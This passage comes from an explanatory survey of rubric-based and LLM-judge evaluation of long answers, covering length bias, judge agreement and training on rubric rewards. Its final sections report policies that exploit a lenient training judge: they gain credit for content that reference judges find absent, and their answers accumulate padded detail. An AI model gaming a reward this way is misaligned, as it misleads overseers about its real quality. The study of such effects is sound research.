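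Of the 19 models tested, all from GPT-5's generation or earlier, four scored above 95 out of 100 for justification and causal depth: Kimi-K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.8. GPT-5 scored 81.8, and the average across models was 73.9. A score above 95 means that most of a model's answers received the top level, whose description mentions the standards of an investment institution. These four models may write like professional analysts on nearly every question, or their scores may be high because the judges compared them with a weaker model's reference answers. DeepSeek-V3, whose own answers scored only 86.4, wrote the reference answers to a recipe (an opening sentence that sets the frame, a three-step causal chain, and at least one counterpoint), and two financial experts then reviewed them. The experts also checked a sample of the judges' verdicts on depth and accepted 87%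 and 85% of them.

Another part of the benchmark gives a reason to be cautious about the high scores. Zhu and colleagues planted errors in long financial texts, including broken chains of reasoning and reversed causes, and had the models find, explain and correct them. The same four models scored between 52 and 63 on the logical errors. This task is scored differently, partly on matching the right sentence, so these scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, which are over 30 points higher. Still, a model can evidently write causal arguments that judges rate as nearly perfect and be poor at repairing a flawed one.

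Six levels may be more than a grader can use consistently. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025) describes POLLUX, a benchmark of 2,100 Russian prompts for which expert panels wrote the criteria and graded the answers. Nearly all of its 66 criteria are scored 0 (inadequate), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (excellent), according to written rules. Martynov and colleagues argue that graders will interpret three levels more uniformly, and that the number of criteria makes up for the coarseness of each. On this scale, A's passage on cost would probably get a 2 and B's a 0 or a 1. But a better version of A that also worked out how the result changes with the price of diesel would still get a 2.

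POLLUX also limits overlap between its criteria. Five of its designers compared 22 general criteria in pairs and merged those that seemed to measure the same thing, which left 13. In the experts' grades, no two criteria correlate above 0.13. Comparing this with the 0.99 in DeepResearch Bench exaggerates the difference, because the 0.13 comes from grades of individual answers and the 0.99 from averages for whole systems. Unreliable grading would also lower the correlation between criteria. Even so, the POLLUX figure makes it plausible that graders can judge several qualities of a text separately if each has its own definition.

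### Dividing an analysis into steps

With both kinds of scale, the judge decides which analyses a question calls for. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead derived them from professional practice. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports that 64 institutions issued between January and September 2026, and sorted them into 99 types, such as reports on the operations and value of oil and gas producers. A typical type has 30 reports, on different firms, industries or policies. A language model broke each report into the questions it answers and grouped equivalent questions about different subjects, and a second model checked the grouping. Wang and colleagues generally kept a question if at least three reports addressed it.

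The result is a tree for each type. Its main branches are analytical questions, each question has one or more required results, and each required result has a few checkpoints that a judge answers with yes or no. One question about oil and gas producers is which verifiable capabilities give the firm an advantage over comparable firms, and whether the advantage can last. Of the 21 reports of that type, 14 address it. It has three required results:

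- the firm's capabilities, with figures that a reader can check
- a comparison with named competitors on the same measures
- the conditions that would sustain or erode the advantage

The comparison has a negative criterion, which describes a plausible but inadequate substitute for it. If a report compares the firm with the industry average instead of named competitors, the required result scores zero, even if some of its checkpoints pass. The tree doesn't prescribe a conclusion, so a report can find that the firm has no advantage and still get full marks. The 99 types have a total of 921 questions, 2,784 required results, 8,160 checkpoints and 2,520 negative criteria.

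The score for a required result is the share of its checkpoints that pass, or zero if the negative criterion applies. The score for a question is the average over its required results, and the report's score is the weighted average over all questions, times 100. Consensus questions, which a majority of the expert reports address, have a weight of 10. The remaining questions, called differentiating questions, have a weight of 20 because Wang and colleagues had a model screen them for analytical depth and then checked the selection themselves. Because the score is averaged at each step, splitting a checkpoint in two does not give its topic more weight, whereas it would in an ordinary rubric.

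A small tree of this kind for the bus question could have five questions. The one on lifetime cost requires two results, the costs of each kind of bus and a comparison at the mileage the city's buses run. The negative criterion for the comparison rules out using a manufacturer's average. B used one, so it gets half the credit for the question.

| Analytical question | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
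|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cost | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Range and charging | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Emissions | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Service during the change | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditions that would reverse the conclusion | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **67** | **58** |

A scores higher than B only because of the double weight. With equal weights, A would score 60 and B 70. B loses points on the negative criterion but gains more by covering two subjects that A leaves out. Wang and colleagues call their measure analytical completeness, which is accurate because the score rises with both the number of analyses in a report and how far the report takes each one.

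In practice the negative criteria hardly affect the scores. The two judges in the experiments applied them in about 1% and 0.6% of the cases where they could have, and agreed only moderately on which cases qualified. Either research systems seldom use the substitutes the criteria describe, or the judges seldom recognise them.

Like other lists, the tree gives no credit for an analysis missing from its sources, such as a plan to sell the buses' battery capacity to the grid at night, though a rating of insight could. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of reports that share a question shows how common it is, not how important. They did not compare the tree with a flat list of the same checkpoints, so it is unknown how much the structure contributes.

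### One expert's report as the standard

Many evaluations take their criteria from a single expert text. The RubricAtlas collection shows how much this can leave out. For each type of report, Wang and colleagues calculated the average share of the questions that a single report addresses. The median across types is 54%, with a range from 33% for retrospective reviews to 73% for coverage of single companies. The longest third of the reports cover more of the questions than the shortest third (63% against 50%). Three reports together cover 79%, and ten cover 96%.

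An expert who leaves out half of these questions hasn't necessarily done a poor job, since some questions matter little for a particular firm. But such omissions can considerably affect evaluation, because each of the benchmark's tasks derives from one report of its type. When Wang and colleagues scored research systems only on the questions that this report addresses, the average score rose by 10.5 points, and the systems' ranking agreed with their ranking on the full set of questions at only τ = 0.60.

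Some of that disagreement comes from using fewer questions. Random sets of the same size agreed with the full ranking at 0.81, and random sets that also had the same mix of consensus and differentiating questions agreed at 0.74, so one expert's particular choices seem to account for the smaller part of the disagreement. In a separate test with randomly chosen reports, using a single report changed which system ranked first in 24% of draws, compared with 7% for the same number of random questions. With three reports, this never happened. Wang and colleagues got these results by removing questions from finished trees, and a rubric written from scratch using one report might behave differently.

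### Scores of ten research systems

Wang and colleagues gave ten language models the same search tools and had each write reports on 99 tasks, one task for each of the 99 types. One run failed, leaving 98 tasks for comparison. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna independently judged all the reports. The table's scores for consensus and differentiating questions come from the DeepSeek judge.

| Model | Overall, DeepSeek judge | Overall, GPT judge | Consensus questions | Differentiating questions |
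|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 50.6 | 67.1 | 54.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.0 | 48.1 | 65.8 | 51.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 57.0 | 48.3 | 65.5 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.5 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 50.4 |
| Hunyuan-4-Preview | 56.0 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 49.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.5 | 47.6 | 67.3 | 47.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5 | 43.9 | 61.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 49.9 | 43.6 | 59.4 | 43.1 |
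| MiniMax-M3 | 49.4 | 42.2 | 60.9 | 41.7 |

Every model scores 13 to 20 points lower on the differentiating questions than on the consensus questions, which are the ones most analysts ask. Claude and Doubao are level on the consensus questions but six points apart on the differentiating ones, which the overall score alone would not show. Claude's 2-point lead over GLM is within the margin of error and depends on how the two groups are weighted. Claude stays first under five other weightings, but GLM leads if only consensus questions count.

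### Whether the checkpoints measure what they should

The two judges gave the same verdict on 85.4% of 81,469 checkpoints. Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The GPT judge was stricter and scored reports 8 points lower on average, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it. The two judges still ranked the ten models similarly (τ = 0.87).

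Two models can agree and both be wrong. The paper's first author, a graduate student in finance, marked 300 checkpoints without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with the DeepSeek judge at κ = 0.49 and the GPT judge at 0.43. These values understate agreement on a typical checkpoint, because the judges had disagreed with each other on a third of the sample, a much larger share than in the full set. After reweighting to match the full set, his agreement with the judges is about 81% and 78%. But he had helped design the method, so this is not an independent check. He also compared 20 pairs of whole reports and preferred one report in 13 of them. The report he preferred had the higher score in 8 of those 13 pairs, which is close to chance, and the sample is too small to be conclusive.

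Two experiments tested whether the score responds to content. In one, Wang and colleagues deleted every passage that answered a particular question. The average score for that question, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with the DeepSeek judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the GPT judge. Scores for questions that shared no text with the deleted passages changed by about 0.03, as much as they change when a judge scores the same report again.

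In the other experiment, they made reports 40% longer with text on an unrelated subject, or repeated some of the paragraphs. The estimated gains were between 0 and 1.1 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. With only 30 reports, the test could rule out gains above about 3 points but not smaller ones. The added text was also easy to recognise as padding, whereas most of B's surplus sentences would be about buses. Wang and colleagues did not test empty text on the right subject, which is probably what a model that learned to pad its answers would produce.

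Longer reports score higher, by 9.2 points per unit of log length with the DeepSeek judge and 5.7 with the GPT judge. Doubling the length therefore goes with about 6 more points from the first judge and 4 more from the second. This may be harmless, since a report needs space for each analysis and the longer expert reports also covered more questions. Alternatively, judges may find it easier to say yes when there is more text to cite. Claude wrote the longest reports. In pairs of reports on the same task with similar lengths, Claude won 52% of the time and GLM won 60%.

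### An analysis can be present and wrong

Suppose A had got its main argument backwards and concluded that electric buses pay for themselves soonest on the routes with the fewest kilometres. It would still give the costs of each bus, compare them at the city's own mileage, and name a condition on which the conclusion depends, so it would pass every checkpoint and still score 67. By design, RubricAtlas's judges check whether the required content is there, not whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues give an example from their own field, where a report can compare a firm with named competitors on all the right measures but choose the wrong competitors.

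The other methods can penalize such errors, but only if the judge notices them. A wrong causal relation belongs at level 0 of FinReasoning's scale, but a judge that missed the mistake would put it at level 4, the same level as the correct version. A judge rating insight might even score the reversed argument higher than the correct one because the connection is surprising.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure errors separately by giving both judges ten rules about flaws in an argument and having them mark every violation. Agreement was poor, with a median κ of 0.16. On three faults that separate good analysis from bad, κ was 0.28 for overstated causal claims, 0.10 for missing steps in an inference, and 0.06 for the treatment of conflicting evidence. The DeepSeek judge found at least one flaw in the answers to 62–75% of the questions and the GPT judge in 39–63%, depending on which model had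 written the answers. The judges had no web access, so they could detect factual errors only from the text itself or from general knowledge.

The rules may be part of the difficulty. A checkpoint specifies what the text must contain, but judges applying a rule against overstated claims must each decide what counts as overstated. More specific rules, such as one requiring a growth forecast to follow from the stated inputs, might work better. Wang and colleagues suggest giving credit for a checkpoint only if the passage behind it has no established flaw, which would require judges to agree on what the flaws are. Until they do, a reward based on checkpoints would be as high for A's argument reversed as for the correct version.

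## Whether judges reward content or length

In several of the evaluations described so far, longer answers scored higher. Judges may overvalue length, the longer answers may have contained more of what the reader needed, or both. How much each contributes to the score matters for training, because if judges reward length itself, a model can raise its score by padding.

A correlation between length and score can't show whether judges reward content or length. Suppose someone adds three sentences to answer A on the bus question, explaining how emissions depend on where the city's electricity comes from. A now meets criterion 3, which raises its coverage from 0.7 to 0.9. A fair judge would score the longer version higher, and a hundred such pairs would produce a strong correlation even though the judge has no bias toward length. If the three sentences had only repeated the purchase price, a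 fair judge would have left the score at 0.7.

A lack of correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a judge ignores length, either. If a judge overrates long answers but the systems that write the most also reason the worst, the two effects can cancel out.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) gives an example of how misleading the correlation between length and score can be. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the same six configurations graded all the answers against rubrics. The median correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the judge. Yet the two models had almost equal average scores (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks), although Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's (about 520 characters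 against 230). Luna's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 with hardly any change in length.

Lin concludes that the judges scored answers on the criteria they met, and that the better answers to a question were longer because they met more criteria. This is plausible, but in this experiment length depends on which model wrote the answer. If Claude's answers were slightly worse and the judges slightly favored long answers, the average scores would also be equal. No human marked the answers, so there is no independent measure of which were better.

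### Designs that separate length from content

The most direct test is to add padding to an answer and see whether the score rises. The result depends on the kind of padding. RubricAtlas uses repeated paragraphs and unrelated text, which are an easier test for a judge than sentences that stay on topic but add no information.

Deleting content tests whether the score depends on what the answer contains, but it also shortens the answer, so the test needs a control. In RubricAtlas, the scores for the other questions served as the control. They hardly changed, whereas a judge that reacted to the report's length would probably have lowered them too.

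Researchers can also compare only answers of similar length, which avoids writing artificial text. But the matched answers may not be typical of the systems that wrote them. If one system typically writes 3,000 words and another 1,500, the matched pairs will contain the first system's shortest reports and the second's longest.

Regression uses all the answers to estimate how much the score rises with length, then subtracts that amount. With the DeepSeek judge's slope in RubricAtlas, for example, a report twice as long as another would lose about 6 points relative to the shorter one. If the longer report had scored 60 and the shorter one 55, the shorter one would come out ahead. The subtraction is right only if the whole slope is bias, but a fair judge would also produce a positive slope whenever fuller answers need more words.

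### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known correction for answer length. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answer to each instruction with a baseline model's answer, and the model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, so its win rate against itself is 50%. That rate rose to 64.3% when Dubois and colleagues told the model to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

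Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of a win = logistic(M + φ · tanh(d ÷ s) + I)

Here logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. M is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and I adjusts it for the instruction's difficulty. The difference in length is d, its standard deviation is s, and φ measures how strongly length is related to preference for this model. The tanh function levels off, so extra length makes almost no difference beyond about two standard deviations. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

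Suppose M and I are both −0.1, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, the sum is 0.56 and the probability of a win is 64%. Removing the length term lowers the sum to −0.2 and the probability to 45%, so the model is slightly worse than the baseline, though it had appeared better.

With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three instructions. The ranking of 38 models also moved closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

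The correction can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to a corrected 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the corrected win rate was still somewhat sensitive to length without such manipulation, with one small model's rate varying from 23% to 29% depending on the length the instructions asked for.

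### Desirability and information

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) try to explain why judges prefer longer answers by treating the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the question), and it grows with length.

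To test this, the researchers changed one part while keeping the other roughly constant. Answers repeated three times were three times as long but contained no more information, and they won less than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Answers that GPT-4 had deliberately made illogical, biased or rambling, with a similar information mass, also won less than half. When the researchers asked for answers that covered all relevant aspects, those answers won more often than ordinary ones, and brief answers won less often. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it evidently did not reward length alone.

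But an answer can contain more information without containing more of what the reader needs. A digression on the history of the trolleybus adds a lot of information in this sense, more than a fourth mention of the price of batteries would. In one of the paper's examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, the judge chose an answer of about 600 words, while people preferred one roughly a third as long.

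Hu and colleagues therefore built AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference in the same length band, such as 200 to 400 words. They used it to check how much of the gain from preference training comes from length in three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model. The models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. DPO made the answers about 80 words longer. The largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the ordinary references and by 7.0 points against the length-matched ones, while the smallest model's rose by 4.7 and 3.2. By this measure, length accounted for up to a third of the improvement.

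### Whether the correction removes credit for content

The main objection to controlling for length is that good content requires more words. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval questions under different instructions, and both people and the judge compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge | Win rate, judge with length control |
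|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge stays within about 5 points of the human win rates. The corrected one is off by 24, 7 and 17 points, and in the last row it turns a clear preference into a tie. The regression includes an answer's length but not whether its words were needed, so it removes credit for useful detail along with credit for padding.

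People may overrate length too, which supports correcting for it. AlpacaEval's developers at first left length uncorrected because people in their data had a similar preference for longer answers. Agreement with people therefore doesn't prove that the detailed answers were better. When Hu and colleagues gave people references of matching length, the preference for the last two kinds of answer fell to 56.0% and 58.9%, about half the original margin over 50%. These figures only roughly estimate how much the content contributed, because the references changed as well. GPT-4 had to write them to a set length, and an answer stretched to 800 words may be easy to beat.

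The same correction brings the ranking of models closer to human votes but moves the scores of a single model further from them. This may be because the extra length had different causes, which one formula can't treat correctly. Dubois and colleagues suspect that some open models on the leaderboard had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers, whereas GPT-4 probably added real content when instructed to be detailed.

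Recent benchmarks report a length-adjusted result next to the main one. Wang and colleagues regressed length out of the RubricAtlas scores. Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the longest reports, stayed first with both judges, but other systems changed rank. The adjusted and original rankings correlated at τ = 0.73 for the DeepSeek judge and 0.87 for the GPT judge. Comparing reports of similar length had favoured GLM instead, so the choice of method can decide which system looks best.

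The RubricAtlas data also suggest that some of the length reflects more research. Claude read about 50 web pages per report and Gemini read about 5, and within a task, the number of pages read correlated with report length at 0.44. A report that uses ten times as many sources may well contain more content, and adjusting for length would penalize it for that.

*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports, includes a rerun of seven models on 24 cases with a target of 1,200 words set in advance. The models still differed in how much of the required knowledge they covered, though some changed rank. MiniMax and GLM tended to exceed the target and Gemma to fall short, so the lengths became closer but not equal. The developers don't fix the length for their main results because that would also test how well a system selects and compresses material. If asked for ten sentences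 on the buses, the model behind B would have to choose which of its 12 useful sentences to drop, and its score would partly depend on that choice.

### Agreement with experts

Another way to check judges is to compare their verdicts with those of experts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for texts averaging over 9,000 tokens, whereas most earlier tests used answers of a few hundred tokens. It tests seven models as judges, one of them both with and without a reasoning trace. Its main measure is accuracy, which for most tasks is the share of text pairs for which the judge and the experts prefer the same text.

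One part of the benchmark uses 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench. Three experts had rated each report on DeepResearch Bench's four dimensions, which include comprehensiveness and insight. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55 without criteria and 0.71 with them. The experts themselves agreed only about 68% of the time, so there was little room for accuracy to rise above 0.71. Both accuracy figures are based on the weighted total of the four ratings, so they don't show whether the judges assessed comprehensiveness better than insight.

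The judges did badly on a separate test of insight. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared pairs of machine-written medical reviews for analytical depth and key findings. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.50, about what guessing would achieve. Supplying criteria didn't help; accuracy was 0.52 without them and 0.48 with them. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two reviews, the judges' verdicts changed on 21% to 56% of the pairs. The test has only 90 pairs, and some of the reviews came from systems that shared a base model, so the differences between reviews may have been small. Still, a reward for insight from these judges would have been mostly noise on such reviews.

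The longest texts in the benchmark are surveys of computer science research, averaging almost 29,000 tokens. Each of 41 topics has a human-written survey of about 23,000 tokens, two machine-written ones of over 40,000, and a simple one of about 2,000. Two experts ranked the surveys. On content quality, the judges' accuracy without criteria averaged 0.58, ranging from 0.28 for GPT-4o mini to 0.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With criteria, the average fell to 0.49. The choice of judge therefore matters greatly at this length, and criteria that improve accuracy on one kind of text can reduce it on another.

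Chen and colleagues also sorted the texts in each part of the benchmark into four groups by length. Judges' accuracy tended to fall with length for the surveys, but it was highest in the second-shortest group for the DeepResearch Bench reports and showed no clear pattern for the medical reviews. Lower accuracy on long texts doesn't show that judges prefer them, since a judge can make more mistakes both for and against long texts.

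One of their cases looks like such a preference. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens on simulation software and related topics, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and some of the gap may come from a judge that scores everything high. But the answer has the same fault as B on a larger scale, with much text on the right subject and little on the point that matters.

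Evidence from shorter texts is more favourable. In a RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of instructing a model to grade. They measured how far its scores were from experts' scores on average, as a share of the scale. GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric in one prompt was off by 12% on 48 answers about biology and by 13% on school essays. Small groups of non-experts with the same rubrics were off by 19% and 16%. After allowing for differences between graders, the model's advantage was statistically significant only on essays. The models in the study are now well behind the best, so current ones may do better.

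More elaborate instructions mostly didn't help. Splitting the essay rubric into weighted subcriteria increased the error of all five models. On the biology answers, checking each required item separately helped the three smaller models but made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 slightly worse.

Telling the judge what a good answer contains does seem to help. For *DEER*, a benchmark of research reports on 50 expert-level tasks, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with experts on 45 reports. The average correlation was 0.63 when the judges rated overall quality, 0.64 when they scored 101 detailed items, and 0.73 when they also had a subject expert's notes listing what a good report should contain. The correlation between two experts was 0.81. Lin found the same for examination answers. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer left agreement among judges unchanged, at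 about 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement to 0.63 and raised the scores by 7% of full marks.

These measures of agreement don't show whether a judge's remaining errors favour longer answers. A judge that scores every long answer 13% too high and every short one 13% too low has the same average error as one whose 13% errors are randomly too high or too low. But in GRPO, only the first judge's scores would always give the longer of two equally good answers a higher advantage.

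## What training on rubric scores does to answers

Training on a rubric only requires changing GRPO's reward to coverage. The training judge scores the answers against the rubric, which is never included in the policy's input.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of computing the reward. In the explicit version, the reward is ordinary coverage, with a weight of 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one grade from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall and doesn't require anyone to choose numerical weights, but nobody can see how the judge combined the criteria.

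A stronger model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is harmful. The rubric awards 5 points for the formula, 5 for the recommended dose and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial. So a rubric can reward depth as well as content, provided that the judge gives the explanation points only to answers that include the explanation.

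### Gains on benchmarks

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench questions. The model scored 23.9% when the reward was a judge's rating of each answer from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the judge compared each answer with a reference answer. It scored 35.9% with machine-written rubrics and 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians. In a separate experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, training on rubrics beat training on the 1-to-10 rating by up to 7% in relative terms. That gain is small, but padding cannot produce it, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

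The HealthBench gains are less secure. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in the main experiments and also scored the trained models, so any gain from exploiting the judge's habits would count as improvement. To check that rubrics help judges, the researchers had a model write a worse version of each of about 3,000 clinician-approved answers. Judges of every size picked the better version more often when they had a rubric. But the model made the answers worse by adding errors, removing information or making the advice vague. It did not pad them, so the check does not show whether a rubric helps a judge reject padding.

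*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scaled the method up to about 110,000 questions. Several frontier models draft criteria for each question while looking at a sample answer, and another step merges the drafts. A model then compares two very good answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional. For example, the criterion "Is the code correct?" might become one about speed and unusual inputs. Medical and writing questions average more than 30 criteria each.

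Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B-Base on answers that scored well on these rubrics, then used the rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3. It started low because a base model has had no training as an assistant; the official assistant version of the same model scores 46.7. The final score is above the 67.2 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, a much stronger model that leads by 85.7 to 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. The small model had evidently learned very well what a medical rubric gives credit for.

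The study compared the judges' marks on 940 individual criteria with human marks, and the larger judges agreed with people at κ between 0.74 and 0.80. This shows that the judges could apply the rubrics, but it doesn't show whether people preferred the resulting answers.

### Research plans that experts preferred

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, asked people to compare answers from before and after training. They trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. Another model extracts a research goal from a published paper, along with ten features that a good plan must have. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B judges the plans against these ten criteria, which the model being trained is not given.

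The judge also applies seven general guidelines to each criterion. It lists any that the relevant part of the plan violates, for instance because the plan is vague, overlooks a flaw, gives no good reason for a choice or requires more effort than necessary. A criterion counts as met only if the list is empty. In a test with a smaller policy, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that plans from a model trained with this procedure met 29.7% of criteria, compared with 19.8% for a model whose training judge only checked whether the plan addressed each point. Claude also applied the guidelines, which favours the first model. But model judges comparing whole plans preferred the first model's plans too, in 69% of comparisons.

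In early runs the plans became much longer, so Goel and colleagues limited each plan to 750 words. Plans over the limit received a penalty of 1, which cancels even the highest possible rubric score. The reasoning trace had no word limit.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the original and the trained model for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes allotted to each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. Its plans received an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

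| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder, for example in checking rival explanations? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do, how and why? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

Soundness, as defined here, is close to analytical depth because it covers competing hypotheses, confounders and robust tests. So this result is some of the best evidence that rubric training can improve analysis, since people judged the plans and the word limit meant that plans couldn't score better just by being longer. But the plans also became more complicated. It seems the policy could still add steps within the word limit.

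During training, the plans' scores for efficiency in cost and effort rose when the frozen copy of the policy graded them and fell when Claude did. After about 120 steps, the frozen copy's overall score kept rising but Claude's stopped rising with it, and the plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so the experts did not see plans from later in training.

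They also trained models for medical research goals and for goals from new papers in eight quantitative fields, such as physics and economics. Rubric scores rose there too, but no human experts compared the plans. When model judges compared them without marking rubric items, GPT-5 chose the trained models' plans 61% of the time for the medical goals and 56% for the goals from new papers, while Claude chose them only 29% of the time for both. Claude's choices are weaker evidence, because on the machine learning plans they had matched the experts' choices no more often than chance, while GPT-5's had matched 75% of the time. Even so, a rise in rubric score is not enough to predict which plan a judge will prefer overall.

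### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how far a rising rubric reward can be trusted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. The four runs were otherwise identical. The reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were not used in training.

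Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes favoured the policy. In science, it wrongly gave credit on about 20% of all criteria and wrongly withheld it on about 4%.

The gap between the two judges looks smaller when they are compared with human experts. On a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B reached a macro F1 of about 80 out of 100 in both fields, level with the reference judges, while GPT-4o-mini reached 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A developer who saw only these figures might well choose the cheaper judge.

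Mahmoud and colleagues measured the consequences with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

Suppose the policy's latest answer to the bus question gains credit for range and charging (weight 2), emissions (weight 2) and service during the change (weight 1). If all three reference judges reject the credit for range and charging, but at least one accepts each of the other two, the rate is 2/5 = 40%.

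| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge run in medicine, nearly two-thirds of the policy's new credits were for content that all three reference judges found absent. Mahmoud and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because a credit isn't counted as false if even one reference judge accepts it. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points under the weak judge.

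Some of the increase may come from how new credits are counted. A credit counts as new whenever the judge marks a criterion as met after marking it as unmet 25 steps earlier, so this includes criteria whose verdicts merely fluctuate. As real learning slows, these fluctuations produce a larger share of the new credits, and many of those credits will be wrong if the judge is lenient.

In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward was still rising at the end, but the score from the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell slightly to 0.36 by step 450. Almost all of the real improvement in coverage therefore came in the first half of training. With the strong judge, the training reward and the reference score stayed close together.

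### How judges credit what is not there

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases where the training judges in the four runs had wrongly given credit, to find out why. GPT-5.4 read each criterion with the judges' explanations and described the mistake in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three groups of similar size.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them, as when it credits "range and charging" to an answer that covers only range. In 35%, the judge credited a point the answer never stated. For example, an answer might mention that the depot needs a better grid connection, and the judge might infer that the case for electric buses fails without one. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched too loosely, as when it credits the criterion on the source of the electricity to an answer that only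 discusses clean air.

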